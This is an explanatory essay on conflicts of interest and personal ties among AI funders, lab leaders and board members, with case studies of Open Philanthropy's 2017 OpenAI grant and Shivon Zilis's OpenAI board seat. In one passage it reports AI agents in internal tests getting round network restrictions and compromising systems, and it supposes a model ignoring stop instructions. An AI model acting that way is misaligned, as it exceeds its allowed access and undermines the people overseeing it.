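# Conflicts of interest and personal relationships among AI research leaders, and their effect on safety decisions

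## What a conflict of interest is and how it can affect a safety decision

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a private interest could improperly influence a professional judgement, whether or not it does. For example, a doctor may own shares in the maker of a drug she prescribes, or an official may have a cousin bidding for a government contract. Such conflicts also arise in artificial intelligence (AI), where the people who build, fund, oversee and test the most capable systems are sometimes spouses, relatives, housemates, friends or investors in one another's ventures.

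Such ties matter most when these people make safety-relevant decisions, meaning decisions on testing, releasing, pausing, funding or reporting on an AI system that affect the risk of harm. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the company's own researchers had voiced concerns. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping the model within its authorised scope and having it keep working when a task became difficult. Nothing in either report suggests a conflict of interest. But measurement alone can't settle a trade-off like that, so somebody has to judge it, and those who rely on the judgement have reason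 to ask what else might have influenced the person who made it.

### Primary and secondary interests

The most widely used definition of a conflict of interest in medicine comes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who in 1993 distinguished primary from secondary interests in professional decisions. He defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest (such as financial gain) tends to have undue influence on professional judgement about a primary interest (such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research) (quoted in Spevick, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, 2003).

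The primary interest is the purpose of a professional role. For someone who assesses how dangerous an AI system is, that purpose is to judge the risk accurately. Money, loyalty, affection and reputation are secondary interests. Thompson stressed that there is nothing wrong with these in themselves, and it is normal for a researcher to want her husband's project to succeed. The problem arises when that wish influences a decision it should not affect.

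*Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 National Academies report on American medicine, makes one important change to Thompson's definition. It refers to circumstances that create a risk of undue influence, where Thompson had referred to a tendency towards it. The chapter also lists favours to friends, family, students and colleagues as secondary interests, alongside money and professional advancement. It distinguishes conflicts of interest from dilemmas between two duties. A safety lead who must choose between giving defenders a powerful hacking tool early and keeping it away from attackers has no conflict of interest, because both considerations belong in the decision.

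In *Understanding “interests”*, Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2025) dispute the ranking of interests. They argue that doctors have obligations to patients, employers, students and the public, and that no fixed order of priority holds in every context. They cite an example from the ethicist Christopher Mayes, in which an Australian fertility company told its doctors in its code of conduct that their primary responsibility was to the company and its shareholders. AI companies face a similar problem, because employees who assess a model are paid by the company that wants to sell it.

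The objection is weaker if the primary interest is defined by the task rather than by the whole person. An executive may properly weigh revenue against risk, but she cannot do it well if someone's wish to help a friend has already biased the risk estimate she receives, because she will not know to correct for it.

### The situation and the person

Saying that someone has a conflict of interest is not an accusation, because the definition concerns circumstances. The Office of Research Integrity's *Conflicts of Interest (COI)*, an American teaching text for scientists, says the conflict lies in the situation, not in anything the person has done or failed to do.

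People in that position often say they would never let a friendship sway them, and they may be right. The National Academies committee gave two reasons for not trying to find out. Outsiders can rarely establish a motive, because professional work involves so many small judgements, and a serious attempt would invade the privacy of everyone involved. Even a sincere denial is weak evidence, since people can be influenced without noticing. According to the Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest*, unintentional bias can be a worse threat than deliberate misconduct for that reason. Judging the decision and ignoring the relationship, as some suggest, may not prevent harm either, because the people competent to check a decision may only manage it after the damage is done, and the developer of a released model may not be able to undo it.

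Wiersma and colleagues note that lawyers feel no shame over a conflict of interest and manage it, whereas doctors tend to take the suggestion that they have one as an attack on their character. Some of the writers they survey fear that this stigma stops people from declaring anything. The lawyers' attitude seems more useful, since an organisation can only manage the ties it knows about.

Many policies distinguish between actual, potential and perceived conflicts. *Policies on doctors’ declaration of interests in medical organisations* analysed 31 such policies and found all three terms in 29 of them. An invented case shows the difference. Ines heads model testing at an AI laboratory, and her husband Marek leads the team that trained one of its models.

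- If Ines decides whether Marek's model passes, the conflict is actual. It remains actual if she is scrupulously fair, or even if she fails the model.
- If Ines tests a different product, and would take over Marek's only after a reorganisation, the conflict is potential.
- If Ines handed the review to a colleague months ago and sees none of the results, but outsiders who know her title and her marriage assume that she decides, the conflict is perceived.

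These terms follow the guidelines for public officials from the OECD (2003), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which prefers "apparent" for the last kind. Training slides from the OECD (2026) use "perceived" and otherwise differ little. People readily misread "actual" to mean that the tie changed the decision. When a private interest has in fact compromised the performance of a duty, the OECD calls it misconduct, abuse of office or corruption.

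The National Academies committee disliked the separate category of perceived conflicts. It worried that organisations would treat these as less serious than other conflicts, and that ill-informed observers could cast suspicion on proper conduct. The OECD partly addresses the second worry by recommending that managers consider what a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would think. This test is hard to apply to AI companies because outsiders seldom know the relevant facts, such as who approved a release or who left the room while colleagues discussed it.

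### Personal ties and financial interests

A financial interest is a stake, such as shares, pay or a loan, whose value a decision could change. A personal tie is a family, romantic, household, close friendship or mentoring relationship between people whose work is connected. Rules have mostly focused on money because, according to the National Academies committee, it is easier to measure than affection, though not necessarily more corrupting.

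Affection can't be measured in money, so no rule can set an amount below which it stops mattering. Relationships are also less stable than shareholdings. They can begin or end within days, and after a break-up the bias may reverse, so that someone who would have been lenient toward a partner's project may now be harsh on it. A yearly disclosure form will miss many of these changes. Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, which covers staff at a funder of work on AI risk, requires grant investigators to list family, romantic partners, close friends, and professional mentors and mentees wherever these may overlap with their grants. They must update the list at least once a year and should add new conflicts as they arise.

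Declaring a romance, unlike declaring shares in a chip company, exposes a second person, who may be junior, may have told no one, and did not ask to be named. Limiting who sees the declaration reduces that exposure. The OECD accepts that disclosure inside the organisation can be enough, particularly for junior staff, and expects more public disclosure from more senior officials.

The two kinds of interest often occur together. If Ines's husband, Marek, owns shares in the laboratory, both his career and their household's savings depend on the same test result.

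Some scholars would use the term "conflict of interest" only for financial interests. In *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, Bero and Grundy (2016) argue that there is substantial evidence that financial conflicts cause systematic bias, and that extending the term to interests in general makes it less clear how to manage conflicts of interest. They begin with a 2005 Scottish judgment in a smoker's case against Imperial Tobacco, in which the judge considered the company's highly paid expert witnesses less biased than the unpaid experts on the other side. Wiersma and colleagues respond that non-financial interests strongly influence behaviour and deserve attention too, though they concede that researchers have studied their effects less.

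The worry that "conflict of interest" is too vague a concept seems fair when it covers beliefs and intellectual commitments, which every expert has. The worry is weaker for a marriage or a shared household, because these ties can be dated, they bear on particular decisions, and a colleague without the tie can often take over the review.

Conflicts also vary in severity. The National Academies committee judged severity by how likely undue influence is and how much harm could follow. The likelihood depends on the value of the secondary interest, the length and depth of the relationship, and how much discretion the decision-maker has. The potential harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and how accountable the decision-maker is to others. By these criteria, a spouse with sole power of approval is a much more serious problem than a former mentor with one vote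 among twelve.

### Who takes safety decisions in an AI company

How much discretion a person has over a safety decision depends on their role. Research leads make early choices that later reviewers may never see, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. Safety teams measure risks and recommend safeguards, executives usually have the last word, the board oversees them, and outside testers examine the system and report. For example, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee on safety and security provides oversight. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting that framework by August 2026, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still describes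 a review role for the advisory group and an oversight role for the board committee.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that independent evaluators can examine and warn but cannot stop anything. The paper also says that the person who challenges a decision inside a company should be someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going through. By the same logic, the pay and promotion of that person's spouse should not depend on it either.

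### Three channels: oversight, reporting and risk judgement

A personal or financial tie can affect a safety decision by influencing oversight, reporting or the judgement of risk. People misread the evidence only when the tie influences their judgement of risk.

A supervisor doesn't have time to check everything, so she has to choose what to check. She will tend to look less closely at the work of someone she trusts, and friendship feels a good deal like evidence of trustworthiness. So she accepts a summary from a friend when she would have asked a stranger for the raw test logs. Because she checks less, she finds fewer faults, and the friend's clean record becomes a reason to check even less next time. Nobody has written anything false, so a later investigator will find, at most, that she didn't ask some questions.

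Friendships can distort safety reporting below the executive level. Suppose an employee runs a test late in a project and gets a bad result. Reporting it will delay a friend's release and perhaps cost her a bonus. He might tell her privately and give her a week to fix the problem, repeat the test in the hope of a better result, or write "anomaly" where he would otherwise have written "failure". Each of these choices is defensible on its own, but the executive who has to decide on the release gets a late and understated report, or none at all.

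An illustration with invented numbers shows how much one reluctant link can cost. Suppose that a warning must pass three people before it reaches the executive, and that each of them, independently, forwards it with probability 0.9. The chance that it arrives is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73.

Now let one of the three be a close friend of the project's leader, who forwards the warning only half the time. The chance falls to

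0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.41.

Out of a hundred such warnings, about 32 fewer reach the executive, even though two of the three people behave exactly as before. The drop is the same wherever the friend is in the chain.

Warnings also stall for reasons unrelated to friendship. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got round network restrictions and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. Showing that a personal tie suppressed a warning requires first ruling out explanations of this kind.

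A conflict of interest can affect risk judgement even when the reviewer has all the evidence, because she may interpret it too favourably. Suppose a model ignores an instruction to stop in 3 of 50 trials. The fault may lie in the test or in the model. A reviewer who hopes it lies in the test will find a plausible explanation for that sooner, and will stop looking once she has one. The Online Ethics Center describes the same problem in laboratory science, where unintentional bias can affect which data researchers select, which statistical methods they use and how they present results.

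A second illustration, again with invented numbers, puts a size on the error. A reviewer should approve a release when the probability of harm *p*, multiplied by the loss *L* if the harm occurs, is below the benefit *B*:

*p* × *L* < *B*.

Suppose harm from a release would cause a loss of 100, and the release has a benefit of 5 in the same unit. The reviewer should approve it only if the chance of harm, *p*, is below 5%. Now suppose the reviewer's partner stands to gain 3 from the release. This private gain shouldn't count, but if the reviewer counts it anyway, her condition becomes *p* × 100 < 8, and the limit rises to 8%. She then wrongly approves any such release with a chance of harm between 5% and 8%. At 6%, for example, the expected loss is 6, which is more than the benefit of 5.

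Outside that band, the tie doesn't change the decision. The reviewer approves at 2% and refuses at 20%, whether or not their partner works on the project. A reviewer with a serious conflict of interest can therefore have a long record with almost no bad decisions, and anyone looking for evidence that a tie changed a decision has to concentrate on the close calls.

The bias can also be unintentional. A reviewer who ignores the partner's gain but, out of goodwill, judges every risk to be five-eighths of its true size will also approve anything up to 8%, because she sees an 8% risk as 5%. Her record would be identical to that of a reviewer who knowingly counts the partner's gain. A promise to be impartial might restrain that reviewer, but it does nothing for one who believes she is impartial already.

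### Remedies

Organisations have six main remedies. Disclosure means telling the public, or the people who rely on a judgement, about the interest behind it. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), for example, Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo state that they work for Irregular, a firm that tests models for AI laboratories, and that their recommendations could enlarge its market. Disclosure leaves the tie in place, and the OECD warns that declaring an interest does not in itself resolve a conflict. Recusal takes the person out of both the decision and the discussion of it. Independent review adds a second assessment by someone without the tie or interest. In the release example, it restores the 5% limit if the second reviewer can say no. A change of reporting line ensures that nobody supervises a partner or has to send a warning through a friend of the project. In the warning example, bypassing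 the friend leaves two people in the chain and a 0.81 chance that the warning gets through. Divestment, usually the sale of an asset, ends a financial interest but has no equivalent for a marriage. Removal, the last resort, means that someone gives up the role. At Open Philanthropy, the legal team can require disclosure to the other approvers, an independent reviewer or full recusal. The choice depends on how intense the conflict is, how great the risk of bias is and whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available, which is not always the case in a small field of specialists.

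## A disclosed tie between funder and laboratory: the 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then a non-profit less than two years old. The grant came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, who would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work jointly with one other director.

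Near the end of its page about the grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed several personal ties. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisors to the funder and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties aren't in dispute, but it is much harder to tell whether they influenced the grant.

The ties also changed after the page went up. The Wikipedia article *Holden Karnofsky* dates the couple's wedding to August 2017 and his time on OpenAI's board to 2017–2021. Karnofsky later added to one of his posts that his wife owned equity in OpenAI and in Anthropic, a rival laboratory. She and her brother co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky joined it in 2025. OpenAI had no equity while it was purely a non-profit, so she must have acquired her stake in it after the grant.

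### What the funder hoped to gain

Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend), analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. The funder thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important, and that a close partner would be better placed to understand and react to events.

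The grant was the largest in a table of Open Philanthropy's grants that riceissa (2017) posted on GitHub that August, and more than five times the size of the next largest for AI risk. Open Philanthropy expected the amount to surprise people and wrote that explaining its full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult". It did give some reasons, including that it was willing to accept a small chance of success if the effect could be very large.

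The funder also judged that OpenAI's leaders largely shared its values. The two organisations had earlier disagreed about whether distributing AI widely would make it safer, but by 2017 the funder knew of no clear disagreement. Judgements about other people's values depend heavily on personal impressions. Someone who lives with two of OpenAI's researchers will have more of these impressions than a stranger would, and they may be more accurate or more generous as a result.

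### Where the ties met the decision

Open Philanthropy wanted a close relationship with a laboratory that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two best fits, and said that this view rested "in large part" on what its technical advisors thought. It also consulted its technical advisors, two of whom worked for OpenAI, about the grant itself.

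Open Philanthropy didn't say which advisors it had consulted on either point, and it also spoke to several other organisations, including AI laboratories and safety groups, so we can't conclude that Amodei and Christiano recommended their own employer. An outsider could also have put OpenAI and DeepMind on a shortlist in 2017. The advisors' views would have mattered more on harder questions, such as whether OpenAI's leaders would listen to an outside director.

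Karnofsky's part is equally unclear. The grant page doesn't name the investigator or the people who approved the grant, and it records no recusal by Karnofsky or either advisor, though one of them may have stepped aside without the page mentioning it. But Karnofsky ran the organisation, so even an investigator with no ties to OpenAI would have been assessing a plan to put Karnofsky, their boss, on the board of a laboratory where his future brother-in-law worked.

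OpenAI staff reviewed the page about the grant before publication. Staff of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, had reviewed the page about their own grant two years earlier, so this was not special treatment. Still, the organisation that benefited from the decision had reviewed the public account of it.

Open Philanthropy knew before the OpenAI grant that applicants can give a funder an overly favourable picture. Its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the institute as both a partner in judging research proposals and a candidate for funding. The institute had passed on an estimate of how many first-round proposals were of high quality, but when Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals, they found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had suggested. Open Philanthropy saw a built-in tension between the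 institute's two roles. An advisor employed by the applicant faces a similar tension, and a shared household adds personal loyalty to it.

The board seat created a further conflict, arguably a more serious one for safety. Someone who oversees a laboratory's safety work has to be willing to ask its researchers awkward questions, and two of Karnofsky's housemates worked at OpenAI. He might have learned about problems from them that board papers would have left out. He might also have checked their work less closely than a stranger's. There is no evidence that either happened. The conflict could also outlast the grant, because a director keeps making decisions for as long as he serves.

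The planned follow-up had a similar weakness. Open Philanthropy intended to review the partnership informally each year and in more depth after three years. One of the main questions was whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping OpenAI become a positive force for safety. Since that involvement consisted largely of Karnofsky's work on the board, his own staff would be assessing his performance.

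### The argument for accepting the ties

Karnofsky had defended this way of working in a 2016 Open Philanthropy blog post. He compared good philanthropy to a business that depends on hits, in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. He gave the example of two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so a funder who cares about expected results should rate them equally.

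He then applied this reasoning to friendship. His interest in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, had led him to befriend and live with people who shared it. If he asked his friends not to advise the funder or seek its money, he would lose the opinions he valued most. When a few projects account for most of the good a funder does, it could do less good overall by missing one of them because a friend proposed it than by making several biased grants.

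Karnofsky acknowledged a "greatly elevated risk" that the funder was not being objective when relationships were hard to separate from the case for a grant. He listed five safeguards: telling decision-makers about relevant connections, looking for the best opposing arguments, having key staff understand the main issues for themselves, asking how relationships might distort their view, and seeking input from colleagues without such ties.

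The argument has some force because AI safety was a small field in 2017. Few people could judge a laboratory's technical work, and many of them knew one another. Excluding everyone with a friend at OpenAI might have left the funder with advisors who knew little about it. On the grant page, Open Philanthropy counted the existing informal relationships between the two staffs as an advantage because they would help communication.

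This argument supports listening to friends more than it supports letting them, or the person who lives with them, decide. A funder can take an advisor's evidence, record whom he works for, and leave the approval to someone else. The project can still be funded, and the funder loses only the vote of the person with the conflict.

Funding long shots also makes bias harder to detect. Suppose a friend's enthusiasm leads a funder to put the chance of success at 15% when it is really 10%. Karnofsky's riskier grant would then appear to prevent 750 deaths on average, 50% more than the certain one. Its failure wouldn't reveal the mistake, because failure was likely at either figure. By the usual statistical standards, telling the two rates apart would require the results of more than 300 such grants. riceissa counted 202 Open Philanthropy grants across all fields up to that August, and many of those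 were not long shots. A funder that backs long shots can't rely on its results to reveal favouritism, so it has to depend on its procedures.

### The critics and the replies to them

Some of the sharpest criticism came years later, in online discussions within the effective altruism community. One critic declined to say whether the grant itself was unprincipled, but argued that ties like these damage trust. If a funder avoided even the appearance of impropriety, the critic said, outsiders wouldn't have to work out how suspicious each case was. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that ruling out all grants involving personal connections would mean passing over some of the funder's best chances to do good. That is a good reason not to ban such grants, but it doesn't explain why the person with the connection should take part in the decision.

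Another critic accepted that Karnofsky sincerely believed the grant would do more good than harm. But the critic argued that the decision could reasonably have gone either way and might have had enormous consequences, such as speeding up the development of dangerous AI or drawing more competitors into the race. In such a case, nobody's judgement could be trusted to withstand a severe conflict of interest. One defender replied that it was reasonable to seek influence over OpenAI's leaders, but admitted that the arrangement would look highly suspicious to someone who didn't already trust Karnofsky and his organisation.

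The critic seems right that a tie is most dangerous in close calls, where it has the most effect. This grant was a close call, since the funder itself described it as a bet with a low chance of a very large payoff. The defender's trust may have been well founded, but outsiders had no basis for sharing it.

Critics also pointed out that both Amodeis became vice-presidents at OpenAI after Karnofsky had joined the board. This order of events doesn't show that the grant or the board seat helped them, and capable people at a growing laboratory are often promoted. But the appointments did change the conflict of interest, because a director who had been engaged to a researcher's sister was now married to an executive. The 2017 grant page was written before the appointments, so it doesn't cover whether OpenAI's other directors reviewed his position afterwards.

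None of this settles whether the ties changed the decision. Karnofsky's concern about AI risk drew him to people who shared it and also gave him a reason to fund a laboratory whose leaders seemed to share it. The friendships and the grant could therefore have shared a cause, without one leading to the other. An assessment of the proposal by people at Open Philanthropy without ties to OpenAI would help show whether the ties mattered, but the published page does not contain one.

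### What the money and the board seat achieved

A biased decision would have mattered less if OpenAI would have developed in much the same way without the grant. In the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a participant who had reviewed communications from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought it more likely that the laboratory would have run short of money sooner, and so would have raised funds and set up its for-profit company earlier than 2019. Its original backers might also have given more. He recalled that OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman had offered the board seat as a friendly invitation and had not been trying to sell it.

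A critic in the same discussion compared cutting-edge AI research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract the next investors. On those numbers, $30 million buys 30 draws and a chance of at least one winner of

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%.

That is the effect if OpenAI has no other money. If it already has $100 million, the grant raises its chance from 63% to 73%. If it has $300 million, the grant adds only about one percentage point. The critic conceded that the effect shrinks as other funding grows, so the disagreement is largely about how much OpenAI could have raised elsewhere.

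The first participant rejected the comparison. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, and had seen investors fund it based on a good story and modest milestones, with no single breakthrough. He added that OpenAI's original funders had pledged up to $1 billion, which it should have been able to draw on. His account is useful because he was close to the events, though he had relied partly on Karnofsky's recollections.

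He was more cautious about the board seat. He wrote that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. But it is hard to show what any one director has changed, and he was unsure how much he could say publicly for legal reasons. The grant's main justification was the influence it would bring, so outsiders have little to judge it by.

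### From public to internal disclosure

In its early years, Open Philanthropy routinely disclosed ties like these to the public. Its page about the $1,186,000 it gave the Future of Life Institute to fund AI safety research lists many. An analyst involved in the decision was a friend and former colleague of a man who helped run the institute's competition for proposals. One applicant was a paid scientific advisor to Open Philanthropy and a friend of several of its staff. The head of an organisation that had submitted two proposals shared a house with two analysts. The page names most of these people, including the housemates.

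In September 2016, Open Philanthropy stopped writing in-depth accounts of its grants by default, according to its post *Why We Don’t Write in Detail About Every Grant*. It wrote one for the OpenAI grant largely because of the grant's size and unusual structure.

Open Philanthropy ended routine public disclosure of relationships in August 2017, according to both its critics and its own policy. Naik's *Open Philanthropy Project* lists a Facebook post he wrote about the change on 30 August. From then on, investigators had to report relevant relationships to the people approving a grant, but the funder generally no longer published them. It also removed most of the disclosures already on its website. It said that its thinking about what was important to share had evolved, and that some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees.

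The funder kept a few old disclosures that people had already discussed in public or that were important to the basic case for a grant. The OpenAI disclosure, which mentioned Karnofsky's engagement, could have qualified on either ground, and it stayed on the public page. Karnofsky married in the same month as the new policy, but nothing suggests a connection.

By August 2025, Open Philanthropy had a more formal procedure. Besides the investigators' yearly lists, it described a list of "material conflicts", drawn up by its legal team, that required investigators to take specified steps. Its examples of conflicts included an employee whose spouse was an executive at a grantee, and one who supervised the investigation of a grant to a friend.

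### The rules in 2026

Open Philanthropy now operates as Coefficient Giving. As of June 2026, its online *Conflict of Interest Policy* keeps the yearly lists and the same range of remedies, but the public summary no longer includes the list of material conflicts. The legal team now "recommends" measures, though the policy still refers to requiring recusal and to "required" steps, so it is unclear whether an investigator may decline them. Failing to disclose a potential conflict may count as a performance issue. The summary does not commit the organization to telling the public about a tie.

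One of these rules would apply to the 2017 arrangement. Coefficient Giving generally discourages its staff from joining grantees' boards, because a director's duties of loyalty and confidentiality can conflict with the funder's work. It suggests that they attend as observers or offer detailed feedback instead, but allows board service under certain conditions.

The rules fit the rest of the case less well. The yearly lists cover the investigator's own relationships, but in 2017 the most important relationships were those of Karnofsky, the head of the organisation. An investigator who had never met the Amodeis would have had nothing to list. Karnofsky would have come under a general clause that sends other conflicts to the legal team. When that team chooses a remedy for an investigator, it consults the leadership, which is sensible unless the leader has the conflict. The public summary names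 no outsider, such as an independent director, to take over in that case.

### What readers lost

Karnofsky continued to help run the funder until July 2023, according to Berger's *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* (2024). He has repeatedly mentioned his marriage in public. When the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had him on its podcast, it told listeners that his wife was the president of Anthropic and that its own largest financial supporter was Open Philanthropy.

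The information about everyone else disappeared. In riceissa's table, 26 of the 202 grants had a published disclosure. These included 6 of the 11 grants for AI risk, which made up 83% of the money in that field, and 20 of the 191 grants for everything else. This is an unofficial count and the AI figure rests on very few grants, but it suggests that ties were much more common in AI safety than in the funder's other work. Nobody outside the organisation could produce a comparable table for grants made since.

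Before August 2017, a detailed grant page without a disclosure was some evidence that there was no significant tie to report, but after the change it was no longer evidence of that. A reader guessing whether an AI grant involved a friend or relative then had little to go on except the old rate of about one in two. The remaining disclosures are also a poor guide, since Open Philanthropy kept some of them because people already knew about the ties.

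Internal disclosure still helps the people who approve grants, and they are the ones who can order a recusal. It does little for other donors who copy a respected funder's choices, researchers competing for the same money, or anyone who takes a large grant as a sign that experts trust a laboratory. These outsiders can't allow for a tie they don't know about, though they might not adjust their judgement by the right amount even if they did know.

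The privacy objection is serious, particularly for the junior analysts whose living arrangements had appeared on a public website, but it applies mainly to names. A funder could state that someone with authority over a grant has a close family tie to a senior employee of the recipient, and say whether that person took part in the decision, without identifying either of them. In a small organisation, some readers would guess who they were, but readers would still learn how the funder had handled the conflict. The OpenAI page left that out, even though it named everyone involved.

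## A director's undisclosed tie: Shivon Zilis on the OpenAI board

Shivon Zilis joined OpenAI's board in 2020. The next year she had twins with Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the board in 2018. The other directors did not learn that he was the father until July 2022, when a news outlet was about to report it. They let her stay, and she left in 2023 as Musk was starting a rival company, xAI. By contrast, when Holden Karnofsky joined the board in 2017, his ties to OpenAI researchers were public on his own organisation's website.

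Nearly all the evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk claimed that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, had turned a charity he had funded into a business for their own profit. Both denied it. *Ketamine, WilmerHale Probe Off Limits In Musk-OpenAI Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reports that, a month before the trial, the judge ruled that the jury could hear about Musk's relationship with a former director.

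The main witnesses on this subject had interests of their own. Brockman was a defendant explaining a decision he had taken part in. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk had added Zilis to the suit as a co-plaintiff, but she withdrew at her own request before the trial, according to Gold's *How a mother of Elon Musk's children became a key witness*.

### From adviser to director

Zilis came to OpenAI from venture capital. She testified that Brockman offered her the job of chief operating officer in OpenAI's early days, Local News Matters reports. She didn't think a laboratory without products needed one, so she offered to advise it for ten hours a week without pay. She began in 2016, met Musk through OpenAI and later worked for him at Tesla, SpaceX and Neuralink, his brain-implant company.

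She soon became a go-between. In August and September 2017, Musk, Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, were arguing about how to pay for the computing power they needed, and Zilis often told Musk and one of his employees what the others had said to her. The others relied on her access to Musk to bring him difficult subjects when he was in the right mood to think about them, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial*. She wasn't leaking, since both sides wanted her to carry these messages, but the founders got used to treating her closeness to Musk as an asset.

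When Musk resigned from the board in February 2018, Zilis texted him to ask whether he would prefer her to stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI "to keep info flowing" or to start distancing herself. She added that the "trust game" was about to get tricky. Musk told her to stay close and friendly, and said he was going to try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla.

Zilis testified that the founders were going through a "weird half breakup". They were still meeting and Musk was still donating, she said, so she wanted to know where he stood. Her explanation is plausible, since Musk kept paying the rent on OpenAI's offices until 2020. But she had asked what he would prefer, and she learned from his answer that he meant to recruit OpenAI's staff.

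Zilis was an informal adviser at the time, without a director's duties, so the texts can't show how she behaved on the board two years later. They would have been relevant to deciding whether to offer her a seat, but no report of the trial suggests that Altman, who made the offer, had seen them.

### What the directors knew, and when

OpenAI's leaders had long known that Zilis worked for Musk. Her job alone was a conflict of interest, because Musk had left OpenAI after failing to get the control he wanted and might one day compete with it.

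In late 2020, Musk offered to be Zilis's sperm donor. She accepted and had twins by IVF in 2021. She signed a confidentiality agreement and did not tell even her father who the donor was. According to Newswav, Brockman testified that she told him in 2021 that she was expecting twins but did not at first name Musk as the father.

The tie became known after Business Insider obtained court documents and called Zilis. She testified that she then told Altman and Brockman, while Brockman recalled learning of it from the press. On either account, the board found out because a journalist had, about a year and a half after Musk's offer. In 2021, Zilis had voted for a multibillion-dollar agreement with Microsoft, and her colleagues couldn't take the tie into account because they didn't know about it.

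Zilis had serious reasons for secrecy. She told the court that closeness to Musk brought "insane" security risks, which she did not want to impose on children whose father might be no more than a donor. But she could have warned the board without revealing the twins, by telling one colleague or a company lawyer in confidence that she had a close personal tie to Musk and offering to step out of decisions that affected him. If her agreement with Musk ruled out even that disclosure, she could have resigned without giving a reason.

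### The board's choice in 2022

The directors discussed and voted on whether Zilis should stay. Brockman testified that other directors wanted to remove her and that he and Altman voted to keep her. "We trusted her to keep the Elon conflict under control," he said, according to Newswav.

There were reasonable arguments for keeping Zilis on the board. Musk had no laboratory competing with OpenAI in July 2022, and she said his old idea of building one inside Tesla "just never got legs". She had followed OpenAI's work for six years and knew the industry well. Removing a director who has just admitted a tie may also discourage others from admitting theirs, though that argument is weaker when a reporter forced the admission.

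According to Gold, the board let her remain because she had said the relationship was platonic. Accounts of its earlier history differ. Zilis testified to a romantic "one-off" soon after she met Musk, which Local News Matters describes as a romantic relationship years before. In *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood*, Hinchliffe (2026) writes that the two were not romantically involved at first. "Platonic" could have been accurate in 2022 even if they had an earlier romantic encounter, and none of these accounts covers whether the directors knew of one.

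The board seems to have given too much weight to whether Zilis and Musk were romantically involved. Musk was the father of her children and her employer, and either fact would give most people a strong reason to care about his interests.

Zilis's colleagues trusted her to manage her own conflict of interest. She may have done it well, but they had little means of checking.

The board could have required Zilis to recuse herself from named matters instead of removing her or simply trusting her. She would have left the room, and received no papers, whenever the directors discussed Musk, his companies, the employees he was trying to hire or any competitor he backed. But the list of matters would have been long. Musk had funded OpenAI, tried to take control of it and planned to recruit its researchers, so decisions about money, corporate structure, hiring and research could all affect him. If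 the list had covered most of the board's business, she could not have done much as a director, and it would have been better for her to leave.

The board could also have limited the documents Zilis saw. A future competitor would most want research plans, results from unreleased models and figures for computing capacity. However, a director needs much of the same material to judge whether a model is safe to release. Withholding it from Zilis would have protected OpenAI's secrets but left one fewer person able to question its managers.

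A written undertaking would have been less burdensome. Zilis could have promised to pass nothing from the board to Musk or his staff, to tell her colleagues as soon as she learned that he was planning a competing venture, and to resign at that point. This would have done little to stop deliberate leaking, since a dishonest director would sign it too, but it would have been more useful to an honest director, who may find it hard to tell when a friend's loose talk about a new company has become a plan. Zilis faced a rival venture of this kind about seven months later.

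None of these measures appears in the reported testimony. The board may have set conditions that nobody mentioned in court, but Brockman described only a vote and an expression of trust. The directors were familiar with recusal, at least for financial conflicts. When they considered a power deal with Helion, an energy company in which Altman and Brockman had stakes, the two men disclosed their interest and did not vote.

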